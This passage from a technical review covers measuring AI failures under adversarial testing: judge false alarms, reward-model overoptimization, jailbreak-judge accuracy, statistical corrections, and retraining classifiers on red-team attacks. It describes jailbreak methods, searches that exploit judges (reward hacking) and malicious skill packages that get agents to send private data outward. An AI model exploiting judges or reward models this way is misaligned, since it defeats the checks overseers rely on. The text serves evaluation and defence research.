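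For example, suppose a judge catches every failure and wrongly flags 0.1% of other outputs. If the target fails on 1% of attempts at some request, the first flag comes after about 90 attempts on average and has a 91% chance of being real. If the target fails on only 0.01% of attempts, the first flag comes after about 900 attempts on average and has a 9% chance of being real.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts check solutions to mathematics problems that an automatic verifier had passed. The table shows the share that each evaluator rejected.

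| Attempts needed for a passing solution | Human experts | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

The share of bad solutions rose with the number of attempts, as expected. Both language models rejected far fewer solutions than the experts did, so using them to check the verifier would have made the problem look much smaller.

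### Optimising the judge's score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a search directly optimises a judge's score. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those comparisons.

The researchers then optimised a language model's responses against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

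Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. The change in the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if the peak came at n = 20, the best of 10,000 responses by the proxy's score would be no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

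In adversarial testing, the gold score corresponds to whether people would confirm the failure. If the same pattern held, the yield would rise and then fall while the judge's score kept improving. But Gao and colleagues measured the quality of responses, not the yield of a search, so the exact curve could differ.

They attribute the shape mainly to two effects. The first is noise. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise shrinks the gain but can't turn it into a loss. The second effect, which causes the fall, is that the search reaches outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

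Larger proxies and more training data both helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty only had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their formula also gives an estimate of what fresh labels are worth. Suppose the developer divides the distance d into k rounds and trains a new judge for each. Every round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

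d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra β d log k is the benefit of the new labels. It grows by the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles, so each additional round adds less than the one before. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Gao and colleagues didn't test this multi-round formula, which assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds.

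*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of labels limits a search. In their model, the gain from M comparisons and a divergence of K can be at most

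σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Searching much further than K ≈ log(pM) brings no benefit and risks exploiting the judge. In best-of-n, this means that n should grow roughly in line with pM.

The experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a large reward model again supplying the labels in place of people. As predicted, the peak gold score grew very slowly, in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the peak by only about 15%. But the theory assumes that the developer chooses what to label without knowing its quality. Labels on the search's own output don't fit that assumption, and they may well be more useful because they correct the judge where the search is exploiting it.

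### What people found among flagged jailbreaks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human verdicts on 6,642 responses from four open-weight chatbots. The responses came from 100 harmful requests and five attack methods: direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and Best-of-N. GCG-REINFORCE optimises a judge's score and Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so together they cover both kinds of exploitation.

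An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored every response, and people rated only the flagged ones from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers supplied 2,370 of the labels and paid labellers supplied the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

People found 1,437 responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. The counts are almost certainly correct, because the paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the rating rises from 1 to 5. So 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms.

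The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

Moving the threshold didn't help, because the judges could hardly rank the responses. AUROC, a standard measure of this, is the chance that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC was 0.64 for GCG but 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, slightly worse than guessing. Direct exploitation would produce a result like this, but it covers only one judge and one target.

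Combining the judges was little better. Their average score had no clear relationship with the human ratings, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. When the other three judges were all wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. Some of these cases may be errors in the human labels, since one wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong.

The researchers also corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack, which is the share of the judge's flags that people confirmed. In the paper's main example, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

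This correction makes sense if the test stops at the first flag for each request. If an attack produces several flagged responses to the same request, only one has to be real for the attack to succeed. With a precision of 22%, five flags would include a real failure 71% of the time if they were independent. They usually aren't, because all five will be false if the target never complies with that request. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request, but people still have to read them to tell which requests succeeded.

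### How far the result goes

The judges' accuracies were measured on a difficult, pre-selected set of cases. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set as harmful, and the set left out the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's output. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 responses and StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of them. A second judge that correctly classifies 57% of the flagged responses and 99% of the rest would have an overall accuracy of about 95%. A developer should therefore expect higher accuracy on ordinary output than the "coin flip" in the title suggests.

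This is a fair warning to developers who hope a second judge will filter out the first one's false alarms, since the second judge would be given exactly this kind of case. But the four judges are older, specialised models, and a current general-purpose model might do better.

The study labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT flagged, so it can't show how many real jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed. The harmful share of the flagged responses stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, but an attack could double the number of real jailbreaks without changing that share if the number of flagged responses also doubled.

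Judges do much better when they check whether a specific event happened. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that load reusable packages of instructions, some of them malicious. Its judges read a record of what the agent did and decided whether it had taken a particular unsafe action, such as sending private data to an outside service. People then audited equal numbers of reported successes and failures.

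| Judge | Successes that people confirmed | Failures that people confirmed | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used while creating the attacks | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Used in the final evaluation | 96% | 100% | 98% |

Every error was a false positive. The fairest comparison with StrongREJECT is the share of flags that people confirmed, which was 88% and 96% here and 22% for StrongREJECT. People can usually tell from a record of actions whether an agent sent a file, but they can disagree about whether a text is harmful.

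Even so, exploitation may explain part of the gap between the two judges. To create the attacks, an agent revised each one until a judge reported a success or the attempts ran out. That judge had three times as many false alarms among its reported successes as the final judge. The two were different judges with different jobs, so the audit can't show whether the repeated attempts caused the difference. If the 88% holds for all 206 attacks in the dataset, about 25 never worked.

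*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a more typical check. Bloom is Anthropic's tool for generating tests of a chosen behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and a conversation that scores 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour. The developers scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated best with the human scores (Spearman correlation 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75).

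Spearman correlation compares only rankings. A judge that scored every conversation two points too high would still have a correlation of about 1, but it would wrongly count every 5 and 6 as showing the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared low, medium and high scores, and found that Opus agreed with people best at the two extremes. That is reassuring for a threshold of 7, but the 40 conversations covered 12 behaviours, so each behaviour had only three or four. The developers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by these same two models, which probably improved the models' results.

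### Accurate by what standard

A judge's accuracy depends on what counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it isn't meaningful to talk about accuracy until someone defines this. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its malicious code wouldn't run. The *AI Security Leaderboard* experts counted answers to the most technical requests as successes only if they were specific enough to check. A judge that followed one of these rules perfectly could still get many cases wrong under the other.

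The requests can be badly defined too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules. Complying would clearly break the rules for only one request. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

Even with a clear definition, two judges with the same accuracy can give different results. Let α now be the target's true failure rate, a the share of failures that the judge catches and b the share of other outputs that it wrongly flags. The expected reported rate is

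r = aα + b(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for example, a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 on one target, but a = 0.76 and b = 0.16 on the other. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and attack.

### Correcting the reported rate

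Solving the equation for α gives a standard correction:

α = (r − b) / (a − b).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates a and b from human labels and shows how to calculate a confidence interval. In one of its examples, about 200 labels narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. The method works even if failures are more common in the test than in the labelled data, as long as a and b are the same in both.

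A judge's error rates often don't carry over from one set of outputs to another. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that dividing by a − b magnifies any mismatch in these rates. On biology questions, one judge's a − b was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Reusing one model's error rates for the other could lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. A search creates the same problem within a single target, because it looks for outputs that raise b.

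It is safer to label the search's own output:

1. Before the search, estimate b from a pilot and limit the number of attempts. If b is 0.1%, stopping at 100 attempts per request keeps the chance of a false success below 10%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) takes a similar approach to ordinary problem-solving, measuring the verifier's errors first and then deciding how far to rely on it.
2. During the search, label about 50 random flagged candidates at each of four or five points. This is enough to notice a fall in yield from 60% to 30%, but not a small one. If the yield falls while the judge's score rises, return to the version of the generator with the best yield and retrain the judge on the new labels.
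3. After the search, label a new random sample of 200 flagged candidates for each target and attack, or all of them if there are fewer. Draw them from the outputs that the reported rate covers, not only from the highest-scoring ones. The earlier labels won't do, because the version with the best yield may have been partly lucky.
4. Label a few hundred random outputs that the judge did not flag, to look for missed failures.
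5. Multiply the number of flagged outputs by the share that people confirmed, and report the possible number of missed failures separately.

Suppose a search produces 100,000 outputs and the judge flags 2,000. On its validation data, the judge caught 90% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of other outputs, so the formula puts the failure rate at (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), or 1.1%. People then label 200 of the flagged outputs, which costs $66 at Redwood's price, and confirm 44 as failures. That implies about 440 real failures among the flagged outputs (95% confidence interval roughly 330 to 560), or 0.44% of all outputs. The search had raised b, the rate of wrong flags, from 1% to about 1.6%, which made the formula's estimate more than twice as high as it should have been.

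Missed failures are harder to estimate. If people label 300 of the 98,000 unflagged outputs and find no failures, up to about 1% of the unflagged outputs, or 980, could still be failures. Reducing that upper limit to 100 outputs would take about 2,900 labels and cost nearly $1,000.

If the reported rate counts requests instead of outputs, people can read the flagged responses to each request in random order until they confirm one or have rejected ten. When at least 30% of a request's flagged responses are real failures, this finds one at least 97% of the time. But human mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts, so a second person should check every confirmed failure.

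## What confirmed failures show about reliability, and what retraining on them changes

In the last example, human labels gave an estimate of about 440 failures among a search's 100,000 outputs, or 0.44%. That rate applies only to that search. Another generator might have caused 10,000 failures in the same target, or none, and ordinary users might see one failure in a million conversations.

A target's failure rate is an average over the inputs it meets in use. If P is the distribution of those inputs, the rate is

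μ = E_{x∼P}[probability that the target fails on x].

A search draws from a different distribution, Q, designed to contain as many failures as possible. In Redwood's project, labellers found injuries in 84% of the test rewrites, all of which had got past a classifier, while the same classifiers let through only a few injuries per 100,000 ordinary completions.

A confirmed failure proves that the target can fail and gives developers something to fix. But finding a failure is different from estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. A search that finds no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate either, because it may have missed the inputs that cause failures.

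### Random sampling

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to draw inputs at random from P and label the results. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n samples is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who finds no failures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 labels, or $100,000 at Redwood's price, and works only if people find no failures. With n labels, one failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. At the 0.5% rate of wrong flags in the earlier example, labellers would also flag about 1,500 harmless outputs that someone would have to recheck.

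Smaller tests can miss rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it fell about once in 110,000 runs. Even a test of another 300,000 runs would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. The researchers also compared 50 versions from different stages of training. Random testing found no falls in 36 of them, so it couldn't show which of the 36 was most reliable.

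### Redwood's estimate for a filtered generator

Redwood had labels for 100,033 random snippets, but it wanted to know how often the complete system would produce text describing an injury. That system draws completions for a prompt until the classifier accepts one, or gives up after 100 attempts. Ziegler explained on AXRP that the two failure rates differ because a violent prompt may need 20 draws, and the classifier could wrongly accept an injurious completion on any of them.

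Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the classifier accepts 90% of completions for a quiet scene and 10% for a battle. None of the accepted quiet completions contains an injury, but 1% of the accepted battle completions do. In a random test set, a tenth of the accepted completions come from the battle, so the failure rate among them is 0.1%. The filtered system writes one accepted completion for each prompt, so half its output comes from the battle and its real failure rate is 0.5%.

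Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each snippet a weight of w(x) = 1/a(x), where a(x) is the share of completions of prompt x that the classifier accepts. They estimated a(x) from 100 new completions, which needed no human labels. The failure rate is then

F = Σ w(x)c(x, y) / Σ w(x),

where c(x, y) is 1 if labellers found an injury and 0 otherwise. In the example, the quiet snippets get a weight of 1.1 and the battle snippets a weight of 10, which gives the correct 0.5%.

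The paper prints both sums as running over the whole test set, but the researchers can't have calculated them that way, because including the injuries that the classifier caught would give a rate of a few percent. The published figures make sense if the sums cover only the snippets that the classifier accepted. The original classifier accepted about 72,700 snippets, including two misses, which gives a rate of 2.8 per 100,000 before weighting, close to the published 3.0.

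| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| After hand-written attacks | 3 | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| After paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| After tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly re-draws the prompts from the sample and recalculates the estimate. About one re-draw in seven leaves out both misses, so the intervals start at zero even though the classifiers did miss injuries. The upper ends are probably too low, because a standard calculation for two misses in 72,700 gives an upper limit of 9.9 per 100,000 even without weights. Ziegler and colleagues add that the sample may have left out a few rare misses with very high weights, which could make the true rate substantially higher.

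Weighting let Redwood use one set of labels for all four classifiers. Labelling each filtered system's output separately would have taken four times as many labels. Ziegler admitted that the team hadn't planned the weighting and realised only after collecting the labels that a simple count would measure the wrong thing.

### Searching for failures without losing the rate

Uesato and colleagues went further and used a search to choose the test inputs, then corrected for the choice. Their method, a form of importance sampling, works like this:

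1. Train a model f(x) to predict the chance of failure from starting condition x. Its training data come from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often.
2. Draw a starting condition at random and keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise draw another.
3. Run the agent. If it fails, count the failure as 1/√f(x) failures.
4. Divide the total by the number of runs, and multiply by the average of √f(x) over ordinary starting conditions.

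If the predictor gives a starting condition a 1% chance of failure, the method keeps it 10% of the time and counts any failure there ten times. The estimate is unbiased as long as the predictor never gives a zero chance to a starting condition where failure is possible, though a bad predictor makes it less precise.

The table shows results for the humanoid and for a simulated car that had to avoid hitting walls. The search figures are medians over five agents. An estimate counted as good if it was within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

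| Task | Runs to find one failure: random | With the predictor | Runs for a good estimate: random | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a factor of about 198 for the car and 3,100 for the humanoid, but it reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34. The gain was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to account for all the places where the agent fails, while finding a failure requires only one.

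People can use the same approach to choose which outputs to label. Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs in normal use, and a judge gives high scores to 10,000 of them. People label 1,000 of the high-scoring outputs and 1,000 of the rest, and find 50 failures, all among the high-scoring ones. Dividing 50 by 2,000 suggests a failure rate of 2.5%. But each labelled high-scoring output represents ten, so the 50 failures represent about 500 in a million, or 0.05%.

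That estimate is fragile because each labelled output in the second group represents 990 outputs. One failure there would have nearly tripled the estimate, to 1,490. By the rule of three, the group could still contain almost 3,000 failures even though none were found in 1,000 labelled outputs. The problem is again failures that the judge doesn't recognise. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimator collapse even when the search finds plenty of failures. Uesato and colleagues note that, with limited samples, the resulting estimate is often too low.

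They suggest running random sampling alongside the search and using the random-sampling estimate if random sampling finds several failures. At worst, this takes twice as much testing as random sampling alone. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, instead mixes some ordinary inputs into the search's distribution. If a tenth of the samples come from P, the distribution of ordinary inputs, no failure can have a weight above ten in the estimate.

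All of these methods require the probability of each input under both P and Q. That is possible when P is a simulator or a sample of real traffic. But nobody knows how likely a user is to type a particular GPT-3 paraphrase, so Redwood's 2,600 confirmed paraphrases can't be reweighted to give a failure rate. It is easier to start with a large pool of real inputs and use a model to choose which ones people label, because the developer then sets each input's probability of being chosen. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) does this and uses a reweighted average to remove the selection bias.

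### Combining a judge's scores with a few labels

Another option is to let the judge score everything and use a random sample of human labels to measure its errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. Suppose the judge scores N outputs, and people label a separate random sample of n from the same source. Let J be the judge's verdict (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) and h the human label. The estimated rate is

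(1/N) Σ J − (1/n) Σ (J − h).

The first term is the rate according to the judge, and the second is the average amount by which the judge overstates it. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √[Var(J − h)/n + Var(J)/N].

Because N is large, the interval's width depends mostly on how much the judge's errors vary. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of the time and the judge mislabels 8% of its outputs, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms. With 500 human labels and 100,000 judge scores, the interval is ±2.5 percentage points. The human labels alone would give ±4.0 points, and matching the combined method would take about 1,300 of them.

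When failures are rare, the combined method can give a less precise estimate than human labels alone. Suppose people label 1,000 random outputs and find 5 failures, while the judge flags 20 of those outputs, including 4 of the 5 failures. The human labels alone give a failure rate of 0.5%, plus or minus about 0.4 percentage points. The combined method gives a similar estimate, but its interval widens to ±0.8 points because the judge made 17 errors (16 false alarms and 1 missed failure) on a sample with only 5 failures. As a rough guide, the combined method helps only if the judge makes fewer errors than there are failures.

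Even for common outcomes, the developer may need a better judge than the one it has. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses 5,360 comparisons in which people chose between replies from a version of GPT-4 and other models. GPT-4's replies won 76% of the time, and a language-model judge agreed with people on 72% of the comparisons. If there were no ties, that much disagreement would make the basic formula's interval wider than the one from human labels alone. The paper trains classifiers to predict when the judge will agree with people.

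Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution, and that the judge was not trained on the labels used to check it. Labels from an adversarial search usually violate both assumptions. The judge has often been trained on them, and it makes different errors on the outputs the search finds than on ordinary outputs.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for cases with very few labels. It jointly estimates the failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches and the share of other outputs that the judge wrongly flags. The estimates are the values that best fit all the human and judge labels, with the judge's two rates each restricted to a plausible range. For example, if the judge caught 16 of 20 labelled failures, the method would restrict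 the catch rate to between about 67% and 87%.

These are 75% intervals, so each will miss the true value roughly a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in return for estimates that vary less. The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that makes separate estimates for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% reduction, which would take 43% more labels with an unbiased estimate, is useful but far from enough to measure a rate like Redwood's.

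Sometimes a developer only needs to show that the failure rate is below some limit α. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts this into a limit on the rate at which the judge flags outputs, b + (a − b)α, where a is the share of failures the judge flags and b is the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags. If a = 90%, b = 1% and α = 0.1%, the flag-rate limit is 1.089%. The judge would flag 1% of outputs from a target that never fails, so the developer must know b to within 0.09 percentage points. Estimating b that precisely takes about 48,000 human labels. By the rule of three, 3,000 human labels on random outputs would be enough to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, if none was a failure.

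For rare failures, a judge is therefore probably best used to decide which cases people should check. For the evaluations it studied, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends using the judge's scores to organise a simple human sample, and adding more complicated corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile.

### What retraining changed in Redwood's project

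Retesting a retrained target on its old failures can miss failures that remain. Uesato and colleagues ran a similar test, putting their agents in conditions that had caused failures during training. This often took less computation than random testing, but one of the five humanoids passed every old test and still fell in other situations. It had learned to handle those conditions without learning to avoid falling in general.

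Redwood therefore had contractors make new attacks on each retrained classifier. The average time they needed to find a failure roughly doubled. Training on only hand-written attacks and paraphrases also made the rewriting tool less effective, so some of what the classifier learned carried over to a different kind of attack. Rewrites that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones rather than new ones created by retraining.

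Reliability on ordinary text didn't measurably change, but the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The original classifier missed two injuries, and an equally reliable classifier would miss none about 14% of the time by chance. Ziegler and colleagues also compared the classifiers at looser thresholds, where there were many more misses to count, and again saw no clear difference.

dmz suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks. A classifier that becomes suspicious of awkward, heavily edited sentences will catch more rewrites without understanding injuries any better. One way to check would be to run the final classifier on the harmless rewrites aimed at the original one. If it flagged far more than the 24.5% of harmless text that it flags normally, it would probably be reacting to style.

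Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites used for training, so contractors could keep using the same few tactics. dmz thinks updating it in many small rounds would have worked better. Once the classifier had learned to spot a tactic, contractors would have had to try something else, and eventually to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories.

Retraining did not eliminate the blatant failures. Nate Thomas needed about 40 minutes to write the exploding-eyes snippet, and a Redwood researcher had earlier spent about an hour on a similar one in which a man's heart explodes. Nobody timed how long it took to find such failures in the original classifier, so it isn't clear whether retraining made them harder to find. The contractors' rewrites seemed to become milder. One researcher rated ten rewrites for each classifier without knowing which classifier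 each had fooled, and the average severity was lower for the later classifiers, but ten is a small sample.

### Imitating human attackers

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a generator could make a limited set of human attacks more useful. The researchers used the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, in which people wrote 16,900 examples to fool a model that decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the generator to imitate these attacks, retrained the classifier on the originals and the imitations, and then tested it on attacks people wrote in the two later rounds.

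The experiments tested two kinds of imitation. Direct imitation trains the generator to write a new statement for a given passage and intended label. Guided imitation adds a small classifier that steers each word towards the intended label. The resulting statements mostly recombine phrases from existing attacks. For instance, "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016" merges a sentence about the population of Nassau County with another about the Crystal Mountain resort.

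The table shows the classifier's accuracy after different kinds of training. Guessing would get about 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks from round 1 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, plus BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| The same, plus direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| The same, plus guided imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

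Both kinds of imitation improved the classifier's accuracy on attacks it had never seen, though accuracy was still low. Retraining on examples from TextFooler and BERT-Attack, another word-substitution attack, made the classifier worse on the first two rounds and slightly better on the third. The generator was no better at the task than the classifier, so the gains from imitation probably didn't come from a more knowledgeable model.

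More accurate labels didn't always make examples more useful for retraining. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 examples from each method and found that the intended label was right for 51% of TextFooler's examples, 39% of the direct imitations and 78% of the guided ones. Of the correctly labelled examples, 98%, 87% and 88% respectively fooled the classifier trained on human attacks. The yield of confirmed failures per example checked was therefore about 50%, 34% and 69%. TextFooler had a higher yield than direct imitation, but training on its output did more harm than good. A developer who wants training data should therefore test whether a batch improves the model instead of judging it by its yield.

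The experiment didn't include a classifier trained on imitations with corrected labels, so we can't tell how much human labelling would have added. The results suggest that a generator needs a reasonable number of human attacks to learn from. Direct imitation of about 1,000 attacks raised the classifier's accuracy on both later rounds, but direct imitation of only 100 left it worse than before.

The gains were much smaller for hate speech. Guided imitation improved detection scores on the two later rounds by about 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is within the experiment's margin of error. In the language-understanding experiment, retraining also reduced accuracy on the original tasks, a drop that Redwood didn't see. Redwood's contractors also looked for new weaknesses in the retrained classifier. Nobody did that here, because the attacks in the later rounds were written years earlier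 to fool other models. The results show better resistance to a fixed set of attacks, but people who could adapt to the new classifier might still beat it easily.

### Retraining a reward model

Bukharin and colleagues ran a more demanding test of Adv-RM by training chatbots against the improved reward model. Each training run was in effect a new search for the reward model's mistakes. The threefold delay before exploitation, mentioned earlier, came from the simulation. With real preference data, the chatbot kept improving on the original one for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.

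The best chatbot it produced in the simulation was only slightly better than the best one from ordinary training, so the main benefit was giving developers more time to stop training before quality fell. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

About 1,000 adversarial examples worked best, and adding more made the resulting chatbots worse. Bukharin and colleagues think the examples were too similar to one another and that the reward model overfitted to them, much as dmz suspected of Redwood's classifier. A different attack might still have succeeded against the final reward model.

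In the experiments with real preference data, language models judged the chatbots' replies. One of them, Llama 405B, had missed most of the attacks that people confirmed on one reward model. If it was just as lenient here, exploitation of both the ordinary and the improved reward models may have started earlier in training than the results suggest. People could have checked this by comparing a few hundred replies from different stages of training.
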